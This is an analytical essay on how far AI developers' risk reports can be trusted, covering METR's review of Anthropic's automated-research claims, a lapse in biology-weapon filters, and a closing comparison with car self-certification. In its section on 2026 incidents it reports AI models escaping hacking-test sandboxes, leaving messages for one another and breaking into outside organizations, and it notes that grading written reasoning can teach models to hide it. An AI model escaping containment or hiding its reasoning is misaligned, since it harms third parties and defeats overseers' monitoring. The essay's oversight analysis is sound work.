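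Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) explains why it could be dangerous for AI to take over the research that produces better AI. Very fast progress could give one country a decisive lead in weapons and surveillance. A model with dangerous goals could do far more harm if it ran the research, and faster progress in AI would also bring forward many other risks. Anthropic thought more could be at stake here than in any other danger it covered, and it gave this danger its most reassuring rating, "very low".

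### February: a survey of 16 people

Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, could not yet do the work. It listed five pieces of evidence:

| Evidence | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 45 hard software repair problems from SWE-bench Verified | Solved about 21 on average |
| First internal set of AI research tasks | At or near the top score on most tasks |
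| Second internal set of AI research tasks | 0.613, where a score below 0.6 would have ruled out the ability of an entry-level researcher |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | No one thought the model met the threshold |
| Trend in the company's models | Progress "relatively steady" for about a year, with low confidence |

The two sets of research tasks no longer offered reassurance, because the model had nearly reached the maximum score on one and passed the threshold on the other. Anthropic's case therefore depended mainly on the survey, which asked staff whether there was a more than 50% chance that better supporting software could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Staff said the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and did not know enough about the company to set priorities. They also estimated that it made them 30% to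 700% more productive, with a median of 100%.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the survey in detail, using the questions and other private material that Anthropic supplied. METR's most serious objection was that the most reassuring answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", covered both someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 40%. If all 16 people had thought the model had a 40% chance of replacing a junior colleague within three months, Anthropic would still have received a unanimous reassuring answer. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in a percentage.

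Sixteen people is also a small sample. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers had believed the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would have included none of them nearly one time in five.

The survey's wording wasn't neutral either. The title mentioned ASL-4, the stricter safety level that a positive finding could trigger, and the introduction called the survey "one of our main inputs on ruling out or in ASL-4". A heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered these minor flaws but thought they could nudge people toward answers that made the model look weaker.

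### Five people and a missing answer

Five of the 16 did not choose the reassuring answer at first. Anthropic sent them direct messages and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk.

Following up only with people who say that the model meets the threshold can produce an undercount, even if no one pressures them. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 people answer, 10 of them believe that the model meets the threshold, and three in ten of each group misread the question and give the opposite of their real view. Then 7 believers and 27 doubters say that the model meets it. If the company contacts those 34 and clears up every misunderstanding, the count falls to 7 instead of the true 10, because the company never contacts the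 three believers who gave the wrong answer. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, and found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. In its summary of the original review, METR described this as counting a missing response as a negative one. Anthropic could accurately have reported that 15 people chose the reassuring answer after follow-up and one did not answer.

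METR also doubted that people can judge such things reliably. In an experiment it ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. This makes a survey a poor basis for the words "very low", especially when some staff had used only earlier versions of the model. It doesn't show that Anthropic's survey was too reassuring, because the programmers overestimated how much AI helped them.

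METR's broadest objection was that Anthropic had answered too narrow a question. If AI ran every experiment and wrote all the code while people still chose the direction of the research, progress could become dramatically faster without AI replacing the researchers. Anthropic's own description of the dangerous ability covered models that "dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. But its only evidence about acceleration was the trend in its models' performance, in which it had low confidence.

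### The right verdict on inadequate evidence

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed based on the original report's evidence alone. But by the time METR finished its review, it had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research.

Someone reading the report in February had neither of these. Anthropic's verdict turned out to be right, but its survey might have looked much the same for a somewhat more capable model, because an employee's estimate could rise from a 5% chance to a 45% chance without changing their answer. So the February report is weak support for trusting the company's next reassurance.

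The review did improve the public record. METR started on March 6, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14, and completed two versions on April 27. One covered the report as it stood. The other assumed that Anthropic would correct the count of answers and clarify that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the supporting software. METR published both and advised readers to use the original. Anthropic could have vetoed publication because the review process was still a pilot, but it did not, and it made no redactions.

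Anthropic announced the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview before METR had finished its review, and the review does not cover that model.

### Faster researchers and faster progress

The argument then shifted from whether AI could replace researchers to how much it sped them up. Progress does not speed up as much as the researchers do. A programmer who writes code four times as fast still has to wait for training runs, and many of the extra experiments will fail.

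Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April, estimates that researchers who worked four times as fast would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. If the relationship follows a simple power curve through that point, doubling researchers' speed would make progress only about 1.3 times as fast, and researchers would have to work more than five times as fast to double the pace of progress. Redwood's best guess for researchers' real speed-up was only about 1.55, and it thought well-informed Anthropic staff would also put it nearer 1.5 than 4.

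In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, derived a higher figure from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If a line of code was worth as much as before, standard economic models implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled how much a researcher got done. Other METR staff disagreed. On the power curve above, doubling how much researchers get done would speed up progress by much less than a factor of two.

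METR's own tests had not revealed any acceleration by June, when METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, but METR judged the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance. It added that the small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic was also consistent with an on-trend advance, but that its tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's ability.

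Anthropic had also made a claim that the public could not check. It attributed the gains it could identify behind Mythos Preview's jump in ability to human research, and said it had interviewed the people involved. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company's admission that the interviews were its most direct evidence and also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly". The claim may have been right, since METR, with far more access, later concluded that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025.

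### August: just under two

Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, includes a section on an updated threshold for automated AI research. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the threshold was a doubling of the pace of progress, and Anthropic said it had not reached the threshold, though with less confidence than before. Redwood had already cited that figure in April as Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". A threshold based on pace addresses METR's objection to the February report, because AI can double the pace of research without replacing anyone.

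By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In its public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could also read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

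Suppose, for illustration, that the private estimate was 1.95 and its error followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. There would then be a 43% chance that the factor had already passed two. Anthropic suspected that the estimate was too high, which might lower the chance to 30%. A reader who sees "not yet" would be unlikely to guess that the company thought it had about a 30% chance of being wrong.

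METR used numbers from the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions are accurate, but only "less than two" indicates that the company is below its own threshold.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". An early warning is only useful if it comes while the risk is still low, so the disagreement about the threshold still matters.

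METR had hindsight that Anthropic lacked in August. It wrote its review as part of a longer investigation that ran until the end of October, so it judged the July models knowing something of what came after them. That may have made an earlier crossing seem more likely, but it can't explain the 1.97, because METR took the inputs from Anthropic's private report.

The delay mattered too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the August document described the situation on July 15, which would have seemed recent enough a year earlier. METR's review came out 113 days after that date. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old rate, it made as much progress in those 113 days as it used to make in about seven and a half months.

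### November: eleven weeks with the company's data

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on the same day as the review. A METR team worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff. They examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, along with data on computing power, headcount and staff use of AI, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyze data. It controlled its own methods and conclusions. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected. In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. METR neither requested nor received use of the unreleased models for this assessment.

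The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. If they had risen by 10 points a year before that date and by 19 points a year afterward, the acceleration would be 1.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results:

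| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, with evidence the public cannot see | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The interval in the top row is narrower than the real uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumed distribution of task difficulty. METR said most alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. An honest analyst could therefore have reported either a modest speed-up or nearly a tripling.

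An acceleration is a ratio, so it also depends on the earlier rate. If the real increase before October 2025 had been 13 points a year instead of 10, recent progress of 19 points a year would be an acceleration of only about 1.5. METR itself raised the possibility that a slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 made the later increase look larger. The lower figure for all developers might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, or that Anthropic tuned its models to benchmarks less than its rivals did.

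According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Including the newer unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in a recent Anthropic system card, to about 1.9, and made a lasting change in the trend more likely.

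METR was confident that Anthropic's computing power had not grown fast enough to explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called that judgment very uncertain. The interviews supported a mixed explanation. One researcher said that staff used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls on Slack, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, but METR gave this little weight. On the power curve based on Redwood's estimate, researchers who were 12 times as fast would make progress about 2.7 times as fast, near the top of the range METR considered possible.

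Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that all these numbers are limited because much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and it is unclear how well the findings carry over to more complex work. The benchmarks are also saturating, as Anthropic's internal research tests had by February.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment without METR's consent, though METR could say when this had happened and whether its findings depended on what was missing. METR wrote that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, some intermediate measurements, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said they were "aimed at removing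 confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

That is a believable reason for redacting most of what METR listed. Rivals could learn what was achievable from an estimate of how much more efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become, and they could use a list of bottlenecks to decide where to put their engineers. A redaction made for this reason might also protect the public, since Anthropic and METR both worry that AI progress is going too fast. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

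The redactions left the alarming conclusion public but removed much of the support for it. This is less suspicious than publishing a reassuring conclusion and hiding the evidence, because a company that wanted to keep the public calm would have tried to remove the conclusion too. But METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year, and the public can't examine the analysis behind that finding. A skeptic can therefore dismiss it, and METR can't reply with the data. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so someone else with the same access might have reached a different conclusion. The conclusion that progress had about doubled was a majority view even within the METR team.

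Midway through the work, Anthropic also withdrew a planned check on how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached any conclusion on the subject, so nobody can claim that the company suppressed a bad result. Computing budgets are commercially sensitive, which may be the only reason for the withdrawal. But without the check, the public has only the company's word on how much of its growing computing power went to safety.

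### The threshold, five days later

On November 10, five days after METR's publications, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies if a company observes the speed-up or expects it. Anthropic said its decision relied on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

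Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR had gone further, concluding from METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Part of the difference could come from what each side measured. METR compared Anthropic's research pace with its earlier pace, while Anthropic's August statement compared it with the pace the company would have had without AI.

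These comparisons give different answers. Suppose Anthropic is progressing at twice its old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, it would be progressing at 1.2 times the old rate because of hiring and other changes. AI would then be making its research about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). The company could truthfully say in November that AI had not doubled the speed of its research, although its models were improving twice as fast as before. The calculation ignores any help AI gave before October 2025, which would raise the 1.7.

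So Anthropic's careful wording may have been accurate, but it was also convenient, because the company could accept the threshold without conceding that it should have done so in August.

### How much of this was bias

METR criticized Anthropic on several points, and the errors all favored the company. The February survey's framing encouraged reassuring answers. Anthropic followed up only with staff whose answers were worrying, counted a missing answer as a "no" and left out the word "modest", which made the survey seem to rule out more than it had. In August it described a figure of about two as less than two. If such errors were equally likely to help or hurt the company's case, all five would help it only about 3% of the time.

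That figure exaggerates the strength of the evidence. METR was reviewing a claim that the risk was very low, so it had more reason to look for errors that understated the risk than for errors that overstated it. The errors are also not independent, since four of them come from one survey. It is more accurate to treat the two reports as two observations. If each report were equally likely to err in either direction, both would err in the same direction half the time, and both in the company's favor a quarter of the time.

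The August wording is a stronger sign of bias. Trade secrets can explain why Anthropic hid its algorithmic estimates, but they hardly explain why it left out the admission that it might have passed a factor of two. A rival would have learned almost nothing from that admission beyond what Anthropic had already published, that AI was making its research significantly faster. The admission became public in November, evidently through METR's work, which Anthropic had the right to redact. The company may have been more cautious in August, when the models were newer. But it could have written "roughly two", as METR suggested, without giving away any technique.

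Anthropic's motive is unclear. If it had wanted to impress investors before its listing, it would have rounded up, because they would be attracted to a company that doubles the speed of its research. Rounding down made more sense if it wanted to avoid alarming regulators or triggering the duties attached to its own threshold. In February, Anthropic had written that if it became less confident about Opus 4.6's limits, it would have to make its risk reports more comprehensive. Holden Karnofsky's remark about the pressure to declare that models lack dangerous abilities referred to earlier rules, but a threshold with an exact number could create the same pressure just below it.

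Real uncertainty explains much of the disagreement at least as well. Anthropic's staff had no consensus about how much of the acceleration came from AI. Redwood, Kwa and the rest of METR had all looked at public information over the spring and summer and reached different answers. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and METR's team had not expected much acceleration either. In June, METR had judged Mythos 5 to be roughly on trend. Anthropic's public statement in August was therefore more alarming than many well-informed outsiders' views at the time. Even if the company was biased in choosing what to report, it still disclosed more bad news than the outsiders had found by themselves.

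Anthropic also gave METR the private report, knowing that METR would compare it with the public one. It could have refused, and Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the August report. If Anthropic had set out to mislead the public about its pace, it would have been foolish to give an evaluator the sentence that showed this. More likely, people at the company believed they were being fair but chose the reading that suited their side, as people did in the experiments with auditors and lawsuits.

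METR has its own conflicts of interest. It warned that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect the access that companies give it in future. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. These pressures would tend to make METR gentler, so its criticism of the August wording deserves some extra weight, as a developer's reluctant warning about its own model does, and its agreement that the risk was low deserves slightly less. METR's mission creates pressure in the opposite direction, because people who join an organization that looks for dangerous AI may be quicker to see it.

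This case shows that a developer's public summary can be more reassuring than its private one, even when the public one is literally true, and that an outsider who reads both can catch this. With only one company and one evaluator, it can't show whether Anthropic does this regularly or whether other developers do it more. Anthropic is also unusual in having volunteered. A developer that refuses such a review may have more to hide, or may only be more worried about its trade secrets, and outsiders can't tell which.

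A second evaluator who had never worked with Anthropic could still repeat METR's part of the comparison by reading the redacted evidence without knowing what METR had concluded. Mowshowitz would have Congress subpoena the full assessment, which would also bring in readers who don't depend on the company's goodwill. If a second reader also arrived at about two, the public would have much less need to take METR's judgment on trust.

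## Anthropic's gap in weapons filters: checking past reassurances against later facts

METR could fault Anthropic's August wording because it had read the company's private estimate alongside the public one. A reviewer can't make such a comparison when the company itself doesn't know the relevant fact. The same August risk report disclosed that, unknown to Anthropic, its filters against help with biological weapons had not been running for tens of thousands of people for eleven months. In the middle of that period, the company had cited the filters as a reason to think the risk was very low.

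### Eleven months without filters

The filters are separate programs, called classifiers, that read users' requests and the model's answers and block answers that would help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic introduced them in May 2025. They never ran on its human feedback platforms, where contractors chat with the models and rate their answers. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging there, so anything that should have raised an alarm would not have reached a reviewer.

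The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges before the gap closed in April 2026. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even an attacker with few resources. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, and that a role in red-teaming, where people try to provoke harmful answers, would have been enough.

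In April, an outside tip alerted Anthropic to a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to reach models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, which was available to them without biology filters for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Published accounts don't say whether this tip helped the company find the larger gap.

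To see whether anyone had misused the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent through the platforms. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming exercises and 62 from everyone else. Staff read all 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming conversations chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either harmless or harmful research. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and it expects an amateur would need weeks or months of guidance to make a weapon.

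This review is weakest on red-teaming, because Anthropic itself had named it as the job that would give an attacker access. If five of the 378 flagged conversations came from someone using the role as cover, a random sample of 30 would miss all five about two times in three. Reading the other 348 would have been a small task for a company of Anthropic's size.

### What Anthropic had said in the meantime

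In February 2026, nine months into the gap, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". Part of its case was that it controlled who could use its models without the filters and vetted those users by hand. It named two large exceptions, a life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions and government customers with security clearances. It said the other exemptions covered "a few hundred total users", but the gap had accidentally left roughly a hundred times as many people without filters.

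Anthropic had been looking for a different kind of weakness. It paid up to $45,000 for each new general-purpose trick that got past the filters, and more than 100 hackers a month were trying. It also hired firms to watch criminal forums for such tricks. This work tested whether someone could fool the filters, so it could not reveal that they were switched off somewhere. The company had also scaled back its after-the-fact monitoring of conversations because it had not found it useful enough, though that monitoring might have exposed the gap earlier.

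In August, Anthropic wrote that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface" and changed its rating for February from "very low" to "low". It added that the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems existed.

Nothing suggests that anyone at Anthropic knew about the gap in February and left it out. But honest mistakes of this kind tend to favor the company, because a filter that wrongly blocks paying customers brings complaints within hours, while a filter that is switched off brings none. A developer therefore learns that it has been too cautious sooner than it learns that it has not been cautious enough.

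### Counting errors in both directions

An outsider can check for a bias toward reassurance by listing a company's dated safety claims, including the ones that turned out well, and recording whether later evidence showed that each claim had understated the risk, overstated it or held up. As with OpenAI's revisions to its Astra scores, unbiased mistakes should fall on both sides, so a company whose mistakes nearly all made its models look safer is probably biased toward reassurance.

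This is a short version for Anthropic:

| What Anthropic said or assumed | What it or others learned later | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond two named groups, a few hundred users had no biology filters (February 2026) | About 50,000 contractors had none | Understated risk |
| The risk from automated research was "very low" (February 2026) | METR found the argument inadequate but agreed with the verdict | None |
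| Its hacking tests had no internet access (until July 2026) | Models got out and broke into three organizations | Understated risk |
| Almost no training still graded models on their written reasoning (before August 2026) | It did so in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview | Understated risk |
| Its filters kept records of a model faking good behavior out of the training data (before August 2026) | The filters had been misconfigured for several generations of models | Understated risk |
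| Fable 5 needed very broad biology filters (at launch, 2026) | Anthropic retrained them to block far fewer harmless requests | Overstated risk |

Mowshowitz describes the two training errors. The first matters because grading a model's written reasoning can teach it to hide what it is thinking.

Four of the five errors understated the risk. If each error were equally likely to understate or overstate it, four or more would understate it about 19% of the time, so this list is weak evidence of bias. The count also depends on judgment. The Next Web describes Anthropic as having "loosened" its biology safeguards on a public model, and a critic could count the change to Fable 5 as a concession to customers instead of a correction of overly strict safeguards. The list would then contain four errors, all of which understated the risk.

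Risk ratings such as "very low" are the hardest claims to check against later facts. No one carried out an attack with a weapon designed on Anthropic's feedback platforms, but that would probably be true even if the risk had been ten times what the company thought. A claim like "a few hundred total users" can be shown to be wrong, so this check works better on companies that publish numbers than on companies that publish only ratings.

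Judging a claim about one model by what a later model did is also a mistake. OpenAI's doubts in February about GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy may still have been right even though models worked alone for days in July, because those were different, stronger models.

### The hacking incidents of 2026

The break-ins that summer tested several companies' claims at once. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. The models got out through a shared software service, left messages for one another and broke into Hugging Face in search of answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unintended internet access to May 26. An OpenAI team noticed some of this behavior in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not learn how significant the behavior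 was, and the tests resumed.

| Organization running or commissioning the test | When the models acted | How the organization found out | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May to July | Its own security alert on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had announced an intrusion | July 21 |
| Anthropic | From April | A review of old tests, begun after OpenAI's disclosure | July 30 |
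| Meta | Not stated | Not stated | Early August |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 25 to 28 | Unusual traffic leaving its test environment | August 4 |

Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had entered the systems of three organizations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding with its contractor, Irregular, had left the internet connection open, although the models had been told they had no internet access. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 also escaped from a test at Irregular. Meta gave few details, so there is little to compare with its earlier statements.

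Risky Bulletin thinks the incidents proved OpenAI and Anthropic right about how dangerous their best hacking models are, a claim some people had dismissed as marketing. But the reassuring assumption that the companies' tests would contain the models turned out to be wrong.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names two flaws in its models that were involved in the incidents: they reason their way to convenient conclusions, and they will do harm to complete a narrow task. The company had warned of both in earlier system cards, yet it relied largely on a single defense, the setup of the test environment, and mostly checked only a sample of test records afterward. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the incidents happened in a part of Anthropic's traffic where monitoring covered only 0.2%.

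All three companies erred toward reassurance, but Anthropic and Meta used the same contractor, so theirs may be one mistake counted twice. The AI Security Institute is a useful comparison because it sells no models. It deliberately gave Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access without proper live monitoring, and in 10 of 122 runs the models took unauthorized action against real targets. The institute was too relaxed as well, so the companies' errors can be explained without a commercial motive. OpenAI's case comes closest to bias, because some of its staff had seen the warning signs and the tests continued.

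### Why candid companies look worse

Most of the Anthropic errors listed in the table are there because Anthropic reported them. A company that made the same mistakes and didn't report them would have a clean record.

Suppose company A has 10 failures and reports 9, while company B has 30 and reports 3. Outsiders independently discover one in ten of each company's failures. The public will then know of about 9 failures at A and 6 at B, so A will look worse even though it had only a third as many failures.

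Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by making two separate catches and counting how many fish turn up in both. The same method can estimate a company's total failures, with the company's reports as one catch and outsiders' discoveries as the other. If the company had already reported 90% of the failures outsiders found, it is probably reporting about 90% of all its failures, so 9 reports imply about 10 failures. If it had reported 10%, 3 reports imply about 30. The method needs many discoveries and assumes that outsiders don't mainly find the failures that companies report anyway.

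Far too few discoveries have been made to do this for AI companies, but there are some. In September, Willison highlighted a report by the researchers Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a software distribution site, in May, and that the attack had not been disclosed. The report weakens Freedman and Hadfield's claim, made a month earlier, that no independent institution would have discovered the July incidents if the companies had kept quiet. It also shows that there had been an incident to disclose.

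Companies can't report failures they haven't noticed. According to the Associated Press (2026), Anthropic said in September that it had blocked each of the malicious activities it identified. That could be true even of a company whose filters were switched off elsewhere.

### What candor earns

When a company admits something that hurts it, the admission is good evidence for what it admits, as OpenAI's "Critical" rating was. It is much weaker evidence that the company has admitted everything. Mowshowitz had been skeptical of Anthropic's risk reports but changed his mind after the August one. He had expected mistakes at least as bad as those it described, but had not expected Anthropic to disclose them all. His approval depends on Anthropic not having left out the worst mistakes.

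Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to compare a draft of the report with internal messages, documents and code, and published the model's review. It described the section on misaligned models as largely faithful, but one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also criticized Anthropic for redacting an entire incident, which it described as among the most informative. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without fixing the problems, citing a lack of time. The company deserves credit for publishing the criticisms, although they came from its own model.

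Admitting past failures also doesn't show that the safeguards work now. Anthropic has argued that its monitoring would probably catch a model that misbehaved persistently. Mowshowitz replies that the company did not notice its own models' break-ins until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Texas congressman Greg Casar (2026) made the same point in a letter to Dario Amodei. Casar also complained that Anthropic had not released its logs, confirmed that the three incidents were the only ones, or said whether it had told any government body about other cases of models acting outside their limits.

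OpenAI was less forthcoming at first. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted its short summary with the victim's detailed account. OpenAI published a full technical report on August 26, alongside an investigation by METR and Redwood Research. The investigators' agreement let OpenAI redact any non-public information, and their task did not include confirming what OpenAI wrote in its own report.

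### Reporting duties that would make the count fair

SB 53's duty to report serious incidents probably doesn't cover a filter failure that harms no one. A fairer rule would require a company to report any failure of a safeguard it has cited in a risk report, even if no harm followed.

Companies would also have to search equally hard. Anthropic found about one break-in for every 23,500 test runs it reviewed. A company with the same failure rate that checked only 1,000 runs would find nothing about 96% of the time. Every developer should therefore state how many records it searched, over what period and by what method, even when it finds nothing. Otherwise readers can't tell whether it searched and found nothing or never searched.

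The reporting duty should extend to contractors, outside testers and victims, because their reports would provide a second set to compare with the developers' own. Irregular worked for both Anthropic and Meta, so a report from Irregular could have been used to check both companies' accounts. The regulator would have to publish the counts by company for anyone to compare them.

Finally, a company must not lose more by reporting a failure than by hiding it. In American aviation, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. AI developers could get similar leniency for failures they report within a set number of days, and heavy fines for failures that a contractor or victim reveals first.

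## Cars, toys and the EU AI Act: when manufacturers may certify their own products

In many industries, manufacturers can formally declare, without an outside certifier, that their products meet the legal standard. This is called a self-declaration of conformity. Governments disagree about which products qualify. In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars, but independent laboratories must test children's toys. In the European Union, national authorities approve a new car model before it goes on sale, while most toymakers declare their own toys safe. How well a self-declaration works therefore seems to depend less on the type of product than on what happens after the company signs.

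### How American carmakers certify themselves

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 set up the American system for certifying vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) explains that the agency issues safety standards but does not approve any vehicle. The manufacturer certifies that each vehicle meets every applicable standard, and must use "reasonable care" in doing so. The law requires the agency to state its standards "in objective terms". For example, a passenger car braking from 100 kilometers per hour must stop within 70 meters.

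According to a notice from NHTSA (2020), the test procedures in its standards apply to the agency's own testing, so a carmaker does not have to run them. The carmaker may rely on other evidence, such as computer simulations, as long as the car would pass if the agency tested it.

NHTSA tests some of the vehicles certified by their manufacturers. Its *OVSC Mission* describes how its compliance office chooses vehicles each year and buys them from ordinary dealers, so that the maker can't supply a specially prepared one. Contractors test them using a published step-by-step procedure. If a vehicle fails, the maker can inspect it, check how the laboratory calibrated its instruments and question the staff. The agency then investigates and may tell the maker that a recall is warranted. If the maker refuses, the agency can hold a public hearing and issue a final decision.

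NHTSA runs few tests. It ran 118 on vehicles and 373 on equipment from April 2024 to March 2025, according to its *Office of Vehicle Safety Compliance Quarterly Metrics*. Those tests have to cover dozens of standards and hundreds of models. The metrics don't include how many tests ended in failure, so they can't show how often a maker's certificate was wrong.

A second office looks for defects, which are dangerous faults whether or not they break a standard. NHTSA's *Office of Defects Investigation Quarterly Metrics* counts about 76,000 owner complaints and 38 new investigations from April 2025 to March 2026, or roughly one investigation for every 2,000 complaints.

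### Who starts the recalls

Makers recalled 29.3 million vehicles in 2025. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) separates the recalls that the agency influenced from those it did not:

| Vehicle recalls in 2025 | Number | Vehicles | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety defect, agency did not influence | 563 | 8.9 million | 16,000 |
| Broken standard, agency did not influence | 226 | 5.6 million | 25,000 |
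| Safety defect, agency influenced | 86 | 12.9 million | 150,000 |
| Broken standard, agency influenced | 16 | 1.9 million | 122,000 |

Makers started 89% of the recalls without the agency's influence, including 226 in which they admitted their own certificate was wrong. The best evidence that self-certification can work is that companies correct themselves hundreds of times a year.

But the 102 recalls that the agency influenced covered just over half of the vehicles, and they were about eight times as large on average. This is probably both because makers readily recall 16,000 cars but resist recalling 150,000, which costs much more, and because the agency concentrates on faults that affect many people. If the agency had done nothing in 2025, the number of recalls would have been almost as high, but millions of faulty cars would have stayed on the road.

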